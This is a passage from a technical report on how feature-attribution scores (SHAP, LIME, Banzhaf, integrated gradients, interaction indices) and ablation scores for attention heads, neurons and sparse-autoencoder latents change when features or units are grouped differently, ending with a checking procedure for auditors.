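SHAP's age score changed by more than the noise in all six conditions, while LIME's did so in only two, both with three bins. Some of these changes were still small. With ten bins, the typical SHAP change was about a tenth of a percentage point, which few readers would care about, but it exceeded the noise of 0.04 points.

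The noise floor may also be too low. Patel says the re-runs drew new combinations of features, apparently with the same 40 background people each time. In practice, two analysts would probably draw different background samples. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, redrew 100 background people for each run and found much more disagreement. For a neural network trained on the Virginia income data, the top three features changed more than a reference level based on randomly perturbed rankings in 24% of the comparisons between runs. On a credit data set, two runs for the same person disagreed about the single most important feature 43% of the time. A noise floor that included this variation might exceed Patel's ten-bin effects, though probably not the 2-point change with three wide bins.

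Binning may still affect LIME despite its low ratios. Patel used the same random changes for the exact and binned ages but different ones for the noise floor, so a ratio below 1 shows only that the effect of binning is smaller than the difference between two ordinary runs. LIME's coefficients were five to seven times noisier than SHAP's scores, depending on the scale, and this noise could mask a real effect. A straight line fitted across several bins would also smooth out the steps between them.

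SHAP scores have to add up to the model's output, so when binning changes the prediction, some of the scores must change too. LIME's formula has a constant term that can absorb the change instead. Changes in a person's age score correlated with changes in their prediction at 0.42 to 0.76 for SHAP, but only about 0.10 for LIME.

Checking the model's predictions would have missed the problem. Binning changed at most 5.8% of the decisions and hardly affected the model's accuracy on new data. Yet for 45% to 94% of people, depending on the bins, the decision stayed the same while the SHAP score for age changed more than it did in 95% of re-runs.

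### Why one study finds large rank changes and the other doesn't

Patel reports that binning barely changed the ranking of features. The median Spearman correlation between the rankings before and after, where 1 means an identical order, never fell below 0.979. This seems to contradict Hwang and colleagues, who saw age drop from first to fifth place.

Much of the conflict arises because the correlation covers all 12 features Patel ranked, so it stays high when only one of them moves. If one feature falls from first to fifth place and the others keep their order, the correlation is still 0.93. A correlation of 0.979 corresponds to one feature moving by two places. Even in Patel's data, age changed rank for 80% of people under SHAP with three equal-width bins. The correlation is high because the other 11 features mostly kept their ranks, but an auditor who suspects age discrimination needs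 to know about age in particular.

The ranked lists also differ. Patel kept each categorical feature as a single entry. Hwang and colleagues' income data has only eight features, so a feature can shift 20 places only if they ranked the one-hot columns separately. Many of those columns probably have small, similar scores, so a modest change in age's score can move it past several at once.

Retraining explains part of the remaining difference. The 20-place shifts came from newly trained models, whereas Patel's main experiment kept the model fixed. When Patel trained a second forest on ages grouped into five equal-count bins, the typical change in age's share of the total SHAP score was about twice as large as with the fixed forest. The fall from first to fifth place happened with a fixed model, but it is the result for one person, chosen to illustrate the problem, while Patel reports medians.

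Patel also points out that Hwang and colleagues didn't compare the shifts they found with the variation between re-runs. Noise could explain some of the changes for individuals, but it is unlikely to explain why age's average importance rose steadily as the number of bins increased, because random errors largely cancel out when averaged over thousands of people.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Ordinary bins, especially if there are ten or more, usually don't change the overall ranking of features. A few wide bins can change the binned feature's score considerably, and deliberately chosen bin edges can make it rank much lower for many people. Neither study tested a wide range of data. Patel binned one feature of one data set for one type of model, and Hwang and colleagues used two data sets from a single state.

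Calculating Shapley values from the same feature values the model uses can avoid the problem. If the model takes exact ages, the Shapley values should be calculated from exact ages, even if the report given to the applicant describes her as "under 50". Age bands are the right input when the model itself takes them.

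## Which attribution methods does grouping leave unchanged?

Even without binning, Shapley values can change when features merge. Some other methods handle merging better, but each lacks a property that the Shapley value has. This report shows, with a short original argument, that no method can entirely avoid this tradeoff.

Suppose a model's output is 12 if features 1, 2 and 3 are all present, and 0 otherwise. The three features are interchangeable, so any efficient, symmetric attribution method that uses only v must split the 12 equally and give each feature 4. If features 1 and 2 are merged into a group G, then G and feature 3 are interchangeable, and each must score 6. Additivity under merging would require G to score 8, the sum of its features' original scores. Therefore, no method that uses only v can be efficient, symmetric and additive under merging. Giving up linearity or the null-player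 property doesn't help, because the argument uses neither.

*Merging and splitting in cooperative games* (Knudsen and Østerdal, 2005) proves a similar result about players who merge or split up. If a rule divides all the winnings and ignores players' names, it can't always give a merged player the same total its members received separately. Every player in the proof is worth something alone, so the conflict doesn't depend on an all-or-nothing output like the one above.

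### Adding features in a fixed order

If we give up symmetry, we can add the features in a single fixed order and credit each with the change it causes. In the order 1, 2, 3, the scores are 0, 0 and 12. As with chain-rule weights of evidence, merging adjacent features keeps their total the same, but merging features further apart can change it.

For example, features 1 and 3 score 12 in total when separate, but if they merge and the pair goes first, the pair scores 0 and feature 2 receives the 12 points. A fixed order therefore needs a justification from outside the model, such as a lender always reading the application form before the credit file.

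Using v to choose the order in which players join can make the effects of merging larger. In one of Knudsen and Østerdal's rules, players join in order of how much the total would fall without them, smallest fall first, and the rule averages over ties. Suppose each of the three features also adds 0.1 by itself. They tie, so each scores 4.1. If features 1 and 2 merge, removing the pair lowers the total by 12.2 and removing feature 3 lowers it by 12.1, so the pair joins last. The pair's combined score rises from 8.2 to 12.2, and feature 3's score falls from 4.1 to 0.1.

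### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power from the 1960s, gives up efficiency. It averages what a feature adds over all sets of the other features, with the same weight for every set:

βᵢ = [ 1 / 2^(n−1) ] × Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The Banzhaf value is a feature's average effect when a separate coin toss decides whether each other feature is present. In the example, a feature adds 12 only when both of the others are present, which happens a quarter of the time, so each feature scores 3. After features 1 and 2 merge, a single toss decides whether they are both present or both absent, so feature 3 adds 12 half the time and scores 6. The group also scores 6, which is the sum of its members' earlier scores.

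Game theorists call this property 2-efficiency: when two players merge, the new player's score is the sum of the two old ones. According to *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), the Banzhaf value is the only one with this property among the "probabilistic values", a family that also includes the Shapley value. The property holds because the Banzhaf value gives each feature in a set T of t features a share m(T)/2^(t−1), where m(T) is the set's interaction term. If two features in T merge, t falls by one, so the merged feature's share equals the two old shares combined. Every other feature's share in T also doubles, which is why feature 3 gained from a merger it took no part in.

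The three separate scores sum to 9, but the output is 12. Rescaling them to sum to 12 gives 4, 4 and 4 before the merge and 6 and 6 after it, which brings back the original problem.

The guarantee also covers merging only two features. Merging all three features here gives a score of 12, while their separate scores sum to 9. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 2-efficiency as roughly meaning that merging players doesn't affect the allocation of credit, but this doesn't hold for the three-feature merge. When q features in the same interaction merge, their combined share is multiplied by 2^(q−1)/q, which is 1 for two features, 4/3 for three and 2 for four.

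This limit affects an example that Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, use to argue for 2-efficiency. A program that reads film reviews might keep "isn't" and "absolutely" whole, or split them into "is", "n't", "absolut" and "ely". They say 2-efficiency makes the scores of "is" and "n't" add up to the score of "isn't". This is true if the program splits only that word, but it can fail if the program splits both. If the two words add 12 points to the output only when both are present and complete, each whole word scores 6, while each of the four pieces scores 12/8 = 1.5. "Is" and "n't" then score 3 together, half the score of "isn't".

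A good reason to prefer the Banzhaf value is that it clearly measures a feature's typical effect, for readers who don't need the scores to divide up the output. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) recommends it when the order of the features doesn't matter, since (man, 40) describes the same person as (40, man). That is a weaker reason, because the Shapley value averages over all orders and so doesn't depend on how the features are listed either.

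The Banzhaf–Owen value uses the Banzhaf value in both stages of the Owen calculation. With features 1 and 2 as a group, it gives scores of 3, 3 and 6, and feature 3 still scores 6 after the other two are merged. *The Owen and Banzhaf-Owen values revisited* (Alonso-Meijide, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, 2015) shows that merging two members of the same group never changes the scores of players outside it. As with the Owen value, though, the scores depend on how the features are partitioned.

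Another simple method scores each feature by leaving it out, as INSITE does with findings. Naudot and colleagues call this score the counterfactual index. Merging other features can't change a feature's score, because the calculation removes only that feature. In the example, each feature scores 12, and feature 3 still scores 12 after the other two are merged. But the merged pair also scores 12, although its two features scored 24 in total before the merge, and the three original scores add up to three times the output.

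### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, escapes the impossibility argument by using more information than v contains. The value function covers only cases where each feature is either known or missing. Integrated gradients moves all the features together in a straight line from a baseline x′ to their actual values x, and adds up each feature's effect along the way:

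IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + t(x − x′) ] dt

In the model 12x₁x₂x₃, suppose all three features rise together from 0 to 1. When they all equal t, the output changes with each feature at a rate of 12t². The integral of 12t² from 0 to 1 is 4, so each feature scores 4. If features 1 and 2 are grouped, their rates add at every point, so the group scores 8 and feature 3 still scores 4. A group of any size scores the sum of its features' scores, and the scores always sum to the change in output.

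Analysts can therefore add up the scores for any set of inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues add up the scores for the colour channels of each pixel in an image. For a model that predicts whether a molecule is active, they report that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs contributed −3%. Regrouping the remaining inputs wouldn't change either total.

Replacing two inputs with one can change the attributions from integrated gradients, even when the model's predictions stay the same. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the length and width of a room, and an engineer gives the model the area z = x₁x₂ instead. The model becomes 12z × x₃ and makes the same predictions, but integrated gradients now gives 6 to the area and 6 to feature 3. The attributions change because the new path passes through different room areas. Halfway along it the area is 1/2, whereas halfway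 along the old path the length and width were each 1/2, so the area was 1/4.

Re-expressing even a single feature can change integrated gradients scores. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. If x₃ is the area of a square and the engineer replaces it with the side length w, the model becomes 12x₁x₂w², and the scores change from 4, 4 and 4 to 3, 3 and 6. Shapley values would stay at 4, 4 and 4, since a reversible change to one feature doesn't affect them. Integrated gradients is thus safe for grouping features, which can change Shapley values, but it is sensitive to how each feature is measured.

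Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider it an advantage that integrated gradients uses the exponents. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, with both features going from 0 to 2, integrated gradients gives 100/101 of the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value divides the credit equally, which they call unsophisticated. Their point is reasonable if the units have a natural meaning, but the exponent is a poor basis for dividing credit if it reflects only an engineer's choice between area and side length.

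### The link to the Aumann–Shapley value

Integrated gradients applies a cost-sharing rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. Their rule extends the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players, each with a negligible effect. The link between integrated gradients and this rule is the small steps that Belahcen and Mussard treat as players.

For the model 12x₁²x₂, with both features going from 0 to 1, the ordinary Shapley value gives each feature 6. If we divide each feature's move into k equal steps and calculate the Shapley value of every step, the steps of feature 1 total 8 − 2/k, which is 7 for two steps and 7.8 for ten. As k grows, the total approaches 8, feature 1's score under integrated gradients. In a random order of very many tiny steps, all the features advance at nearly the same pace, so the average over orders approaches the result along the straight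 line that integrated gradients uses. A merged group keeps all its members' steps, so it doesn't lose credit as it would if it became a single player.

For models like 12x₁x₂x₃, which are linear in each feature separately, dividing each feature's move from baseline to actual value into steps doesn't change the attributions. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves that only one method meets its five conditions for such models, even when functions of single features are added. For other models, integrated gradients and the Shapley value can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), where x₁ moves from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to feature 1, because it limits the output at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the actual values. The Shapley value gives each feature half. They consider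 the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

The scores also depend on the baseline and the path. If the baseline for 12x₁x₂x₃ has features 1 and 2 at 1, feature 3 gets all 12 points. In an image with a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero, however much the model relies on it, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. A path that changes one feature at a time gives the fixed-order scores of 0, 0 and 12. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats symmetric features alike.

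Integrated gradients also needs a model whose output changes smoothly enough to have gradients, which rules out ensembles of decision trees. For neural networks, it takes much less computation than exact Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the change in output, and they advise checking that the two match.

### Reporting interactions separately

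A method can also report the interaction terms themselves instead of dividing joint effects. In the example, the only nonzero term is 12 for features 1, 2 and 3. After the merge it becomes 12 for G and feature 3, because interaction terms merge exactly. The drawback is that the number of terms grows quickly, from 1,023 for 10 features to more than a million for 20.

Interaction indices shorten the list by scoring only sets of up to k features. With 20 features and k = 2, there are 210 scores. Each index needs a rule for handling interactions among more than k features, and these rules differ widely. The table shows the scores from five indices with k = 2, for a model that outputs 12 only when all three of its features are present.

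| Index | Each single feature | Each pair | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Faith-Shap | −2 | 6 | 12 |
| Shapley interaction | 4 | 6 | 30 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 3 | 6 | 27 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1.33 | 2.67 | 12 |

Shapley–Taylor reports interactions of up to k features exactly and divides each larger one equally among the sets of k features inside it. Here, each of the three pairs gets 4. The two pairs that link features 1 and 2 to feature 3 total 8 before the merge, but G and feature 3 get 12 after it. The extra 4 had gone to the pair of features 1 and 2, which no longer exists.

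Faith-Shap fits its scores to reproduce v as closely as possible while matching the full output exactly. Its scores imply an output of −2 with one feature, 2 with two and 12 with all three, while the true outputs are 0, 0 and 12. No feature ever lowers the output, though a reader might take the −2 to mean that each one does. The negative scores disappear after the merge because two players have no interactions larger than a pair. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that Faith-Shap is also impractical for whole images because there are too many subsets.

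If a model has no interactions of more than k features, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap both report the exact interaction terms, and merging causes no inconsistency.

The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices count a large interaction repeatedly, once for every smaller set inside it. For a set of s features inside an interaction of t, the Shapley version counts 1/(t − s + 1) of the interaction and the Banzhaf version 1/2^(t−s). Patel and colleagues prove that 2-efficiency extends to the Banzhaf version. The scores for features 1 and 3 and for features 2 and 3 are 6 each, and the score for G and feature 3 is 12. (For a pair in this kind of model, their paper gives the whole interaction as the score, but their formula gives half of it.)

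Integrated Hessians applies integrated gradients twice, so it is additive in the same way. If we treat features 1 and 2 as a group, the group's own score is 1.33 + 1.33 + 2.67 = 5.33, and its interaction with feature 3 is 2.67 + 2.67 = 5.33. But Integrated Hessians assigns credit to single features even when the whole effect comes from their interaction. For the model x₁x₂, with both features going from 0 to 1, it gives each feature 1/4 and the pair only 1/2.

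### Models that only add

Generalized additive models avoid the problem because they add up a separate function of each feature, so a group's contribution is the sum of its members' contributions. However, they cannot represent an output that requires several features at once. Fitted by least squares to the eight combinations of the three features, with each combination equally common, an additive model predicts −3 plus 3 for every feature present. When all three are present, it predicts 6, which is half the correct output. The 3 added for each feature is its Banzhaf value, because Banzhaf values are also the coefficients of the best linear fit to v.

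Modellers often add joint terms to an additive model for a few chosen pairs of features, such as income and debt. A group's total is still exact if the group contains both features of each pair or neither. If it contains income but not debt, its total depends on how the joint term is shared between them. Even when the model's formula is purely additive, correlated features can interact under the conditional version of v.

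### The methods side by side

Switching methods to avoid the effects of grouping can change an explanation more than the grouping did. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between different methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It therefore makes sense to consider which question a method is meant to answer before considering how merging affects it.

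The table shows the attributions for the output of 12 that requires all three features, before and after merging features 1 and 2 into G. For integrated gradients, the model is 12x₁x₂x₃ and the baseline is 0.

| Method | Features 1, 2, 3 | G, feature 3 | Group equals sum of members? | Scores sum to output? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 4, 4, 4 | 6, 6 | Not in general | Yes | Depends on which features are merged |
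| Owen value, with 1 and 2 grouped | 3, 3, 6 | 6, 6 | For the chosen groups | Yes | Depends on the partition |
| Fixed order 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 12 | 0, 12 | For neighbours in the order | Yes | Depends on the order |
| Banzhaf value | 3, 3, 3 | 6, 6 | For one pair at a time | No | Other features' scores can change |
| Leaving one feature out | 12, 12, 12 | 12, 12 | No | No | Counts joint effects repeatedly |
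| Integrated gradients | 4, 4, 4 | 8, 4 | Yes | Yes | Depends on baseline, path and units |
| All interaction terms | 12 for the three together | 12 for the two together | Yes, including terms inside the group | Yes | Up to 2ⁿ − 1 numbers |
| Shapley–Taylor, up to pairs | 4 for each pair | 12 for the pair | Only without larger interactions | Yes | Moves larger interactions to pairs |
| Additive model | 3, 3, 3 | 6, 3 | Yes | Only to its own output | Replaces the model and fits this output badly |

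## Does the same problem affect explanations of a network's internal parts?

Researchers also score the internal parts of neural networks, usually by removing one part at a time. This method gave the scores of 12, 12 and 12 in the last table. The parts can be whole layers, single neurons or attention heads, which carry information from one word of a text to another. They can also be features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

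To remove a part, which is called ablation, the researcher sets its output to zero, or replaces it with its average output or its output on another text, and records how the model's answer changes. Suppose two heads are redundant, so either one is enough to raise the score of the right answer by 10 points. The table compares them with two heads that are both needed and two that work independently.

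| Model | Loss without A | Loss without B | Sum | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Both heads are needed | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Each head adds 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Removing one head at a time has the same problem as leaving out one finding at a time in INSITE. Heads that back each other up look useless, and an effect that needs both heads is counted twice. The pair gets 10 in every model when it is scored as one unit. The Shapley value gives each head 5 in all three models, but computing it exactly for a small language model with 144 heads would require 2¹⁴⁴ combinations of heads.

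### Self-repair

Removing part of a language model often does little damage because other parts compensate, an effect researchers call self-repair. The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. In the test, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to supply the name Mary. In 2022, researchers traced the circuit for this task (the set of parts that carry it out) and found backup attention heads that took over when the main ones were removed.

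In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the main heads' effect these backups hide. The logit of the right name normally exceeds that of the wrong name by 2.57. Removing the three main heads lowers this gap by only 0.28, because the direct contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

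To find backups, Gong and colleagues score each head by how much its ablation effect grows after the main heads are removed. This score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score calculated on the intact model. They also prove that measurements of single heads in an intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant head, because they miss the interaction terms that link the backup to the main heads.

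Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on during self-repair. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried just over half of the effect. Instead of simply removing the core's signal, Ahmad and colleagues varied its strength λ, where 1 is normal, 0 means no signal and −1 means the opposite signal. The contribution of a later unit then followed an almost straight line:

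contribution = a + γλ

Here a is the unit's contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ is the slope. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call the units with negative slopes counterweights. Many push against the core's answer in the normal model and push less as the core's signal weakens, which looks like repair. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

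On this account, setting a neuron to zero and replacing it with its average change its value by different amounts, so the two methods can give the same neuron different scores. The straight line holds only up to a full reversal of the signal. The 81 units were chosen because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so other units may behave differently.

The two kinds of repair can occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten information-retrieving heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. The backup heads contributed more with each removal, while the effect of heads that suppress copying gradually shrank to almost nothing.

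### When the whole scores less than a part

Removing more of a model can even do less damage. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) repeated the Mary and John test with 1,000 pairs of prompts. They replaced the heads' outputs with those from a prompt that had no repeated name.

| Heads replaced | Fall in the gap between the two names |
|---|---|
| The circuit's 26 heads | 4.75 |
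| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

The other 118 heads help the model while the circuit is working. Once the circuit has been replaced, they push the output towards the wrong name, and replacing them too raises the gap by 1.08, so no single score for these heads can describe both effects.

A head's score also depends on whether researchers remove it from a working model or restore it to a disrupted one. In the example where either head is enough, a head scores 0 when removed from the full model but 10 when restored by itself. The most important name-writing head in GPT-2 small similarly scores 0.29 when removed and 2.58 when restored. Heads that detect repeated names score higher when removed than when restored, because they are useful only when other heads can use their output. Across all heads, the removal and restoration rankings had a correlation of 0.51 in GPT-2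 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. When the replacement prompt only swapped the two names, the correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.92.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found less backup than expected. Removing the main heads hardly changed the effect of three of the four backup heads that most resemble them. The results aren't directly comparable with those of Gong and colleagues, who tracked the heads' direct contributions to the output, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the heads' total effect and used a different replacement.

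Other models show gaps in both directions. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) reports that in AlphaMed-8B, a medical language model, removing selected heads and neurons together had an effect of about 5.8, while their separate effects added up to 7.6. The differences in the other models it tested were too small to interpret without repeating the experiment. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines heads that continue repeated text. In four models, the separate effects of the five strongest heads and of the rest of their group added up to much more than the effect of removing the whole group.

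Some apparent interactions may come from the choice of scale. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied models that flatter or agree with users too readily. Removing ten heads together had an effect 0.96 times the sum of their separate effects for one type of this behaviour, and 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum for two others. The paper measured effects by KL divergence, the relative entropy that INSITE uses. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. If two heads each shift the logits by the same small amount in the same direction, their joint KL divergence is therefore about twice the sum of their separate ones, even though their effects on the logits add exactly.

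Counting changed answers can also mislead. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models given a picture that conflicts with what they have learned. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-VL, when removing 21 heads together changed the answer, no single removal did so in 85.5% of cases. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%. The paper treats this as a measure of redundancy, but individual removals did reduce the gap between answers by 0.2 to 1.7 points. Heads with purely additive effects would give the same result if none was strong enough to change the answer alone.

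### Dictionaries of different sizes

The researcher chooses how many features, usually called latents, a sparse autoencoder's dictionary contains. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger dictionary, it split into three latents, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. If removing the original latent lowers a score by 6 points on any base64 text, and the three kinds are equally common, removing one of the new latents lowers it by only 2 points on average. Several latents can also share a concept on the same input, and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) shows that each then gets only a fraction of the score that a single latent would get.

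Adding up the scores can undo a simple split like this, but larger dictionaries also combine concepts. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", because training rewards using fewer latents at a time. Suppose blue adds 4 points to some output and square adds 2. The small dictionary gives these two scores, while the large one gives "blue square" a score of 6. Adding up the scores for blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles doesn't recover the score for blue, because each also includes a shape's contribution.

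To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues moved latents between dictionaries for GPT-2 small with 768 to 98,304 entries. Some latents from larger dictionaries added information that the smaller ones lacked, while others duplicated information they already had. They then trained another autoencoder to break the latents into pieces. The pieces of the Albert Einstein latent included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with E. Across all the latents, the pieces accounted for only 55% of the variation, but GPT-4o-mini could still use descriptions of a latent's pieces to pick it out of five options 73% of the time.

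Sometimes a specific latent takes over part of a general one, which researchers call absorption. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a latent for female names that stops responding to "Lily" because "Lily" has its own latent. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), describes a spelling experiment with the word "short". Removing one absorbing latent lowered the correct letter's score by more than 6 points relative to other letters, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. Anyone who looked only at a general latent for that letter would conclude that the model hardly used the concept here. In a comparison of many dictionaries, absorption was more common in larger ones, with average rates of up to about 35%.

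One response is to score related latents as a family. *HiPACE* (2026) found that general and specific directions, such as "fruit" and "apple", had comparable effects, and it attributes the effect to the family as a whole. This avoids crediting one latent arbitrarily, but someone has to decide which latents belong to the family.

### Supernodes and sentences

Analysts make the same kind of decision when they simplify attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers developed in 2025 to trace how a language model reaches an answer. The nodes are active features, and the links show how strongly one feature affects another. Because a graph can have too many nodes to read, analysts merge those that seem to play a similar role into "supernodes".

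According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), researchers draw these graphs by replacing the model with a version that is linear apart from its features and has fixed attention patterns. Direct effects in this version add up, so merging nodes doesn't change their total effect on a later node. But merging can hide effects that offset each other. If one node adds 5 points to an answer's score and another subtracts 4, a supernode containing both adds only 1 and looks unimportant.

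*ADAG* (2026) notes that analysts have done this merging by hand and that it is unclear what makes a good supernode. Its method clusters nodes automatically and penalises groups whose members have opposing effects. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has a language model do the grouping. This method ignores where in the network and the text each feature is active, but its groups can still be informative. In one graph for Gemma-2-2B, supernodes about rivers were active even though the text didn't mention water, and Gemma went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River".

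Grouping matters for a language model's inputs as well. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but readers usually want to know which sentence influenced an answer. To score a sentence, *TokenShapley* (2025) adds up its token scores, *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adds up only the positive ones, and *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) takes the average. Suppose one sentence has four tokens with scores of 5, 3, −4 and 0, and another has two tokens with scores of 3 and 0. The first sentence scores higher if we add all the token scores (4 to 3) or only the positive ones (8 to 3), but the second scores higher if we average them (1.5 to 1).

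| Rule | Longer sentence | Shorter sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 3 |
| Sum of positive scores | 8 | 3 |
| Average | 1 | 1.5 |

The longer sentence ranks first under both sums and second under the average. Removing each sentence as a whole could give yet another answer. *TokenShapley* also adds up scores over the tokens of the model's response, which is valid because Shapley values are linear. But adding up Shapley values over the tokens of an input sentence can give a different result from computing one Shapley value for the whole sentence.

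### Is there only one circuit?

Even when everyone agrees on the units, several circuits can explain the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They tested every possible circuit and found 85 that did the task perfectly. Each of these had, on average, 536 valid interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. The number of explanations rose steeply with network size but fell when they trained a network on several tasks at once.

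*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in GPT-2. In the Mary and John test, two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections each gave the right answer every time, although they shared only 96 connections. A set of 20 circuits used 7,382 connections in total, but only 11 of those connections appeared in every circuit.

This small overlap exaggerates how different the circuits are, since Chen and colleagues also report that 11 shared connections alone gave over 90% accuracy. Three of these connections reached 86.7% by themselves. Removing any one of the three from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. Accuracy depends only on which name has the higher score, so removing one connection may have narrowed the gap between the scores without changing the answer.

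Whether the three connections seem essential depends on how the prompts are grouped. When Chen and colleagues removed them from circuits they had already found, average accuracy on the whole task fell to 52.3%. When they searched again with the three connections ruled out, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. But when they divided the prompts by the order of the two names, they found working circuits for each type that used none of the three.

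### Useful without being unique

A circuit or group of neurons can still be useful when others would do the same job. Méloux and colleagues note that, in practice, an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict or control what a model does. Leask and colleagues similarly advise choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

The best evidence for this view comes from interventions that change a model's answer in a predictable way. The interpretability company Goodfire asked Qwen3-32B a riddle whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons related to the film, the model answered "Simba" instead. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tried a similar experiment on three smaller models with two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the film's main character. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12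 neurons with their activations on the simpler question of who the main character is. In 26 of 32 cases, the model then began its answer with the intermediate name, such as Simba. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never changed the preferred answer.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. The full group reversed the model's preference between the two names in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it. Such alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its original answer. The neurons had similar effects when Yavuz rephrased the question and much weaker effects on other questions, so they give some control over a particular answer, though other neurons could too.

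An intervention can also change a model's answers for reasons that have little to do with the specific question. In another test, Yavuz set 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero, which reduced the right answer's lead on questions about capital cities by 27%. The neurons' effects added up almost perfectly and carried over to new questions. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly constant across questions. The model's answers depended on these neurons, but there was no evidence that the neurons carried information about any particular city.

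How much uniqueness matters depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to change an answer needs only one group of neurons that works. But to make sure a model has lost a dangerous ability, the engineer has to deal with every group that could supply it, including backups that score zero while the main parts are working.

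## How can one check whether an explanation depends on its grouping?

The most direct check is to change the groups and see which conclusions change. A score that changes isn't necessarily wrong, because each partition defines a different game. But a conclusion that doesn't mention the grouping, such as "her age counted in her favour", is a problem if it holds for one reasonable partition and fails for another.

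### A procedure for an auditor

An auditor who can run the model could proceed in seven steps:

1. Write down the question and the contrast, such as "Why is this applicant's risk of default 50%, when the average is 20%?" If the model has several classes, name the two that the explanation compares.
2. Record the value function, the baseline or background data, the encoding of each feature, any bins, and the partition.
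3. Choose several defensible partitions before seeing any scores.
4. Recompute the scores for each partition, keeping the model, the case and everything else in step 2 the same.
5. Repeat the original calculation with new random seeds and new background samples to measure its noise.
6. Measure the interactions that cross group boundaries.
7. Report which conclusions hold for every partition: the sign of a score, the top feature, and the rough size.

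The third step comes early because an auditor who keeps trying partitions could find one that gives the desired answer, as Hwang and colleagues' optimiser did with age bins. The alternatives should include separate features and at least one grouping that someone might use in practice. For images, an auditor can use *occlusion*, which hides part of the picture behind a square, and vary the square's size. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) notes that changing the size can change which regions the method highlights.

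Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist that covers the second step and parts of several others.

| Part of the checklist | What to report |
|---|---|
| The question | Model and output; definition and grouping of features; baseline |
| The method | Value function; path or sampling design; axioms satisfied; approximation error and random seeds |
| The evidence | Sanity checks; a measure of faithfulness or stability; known weaknesses in this setting |

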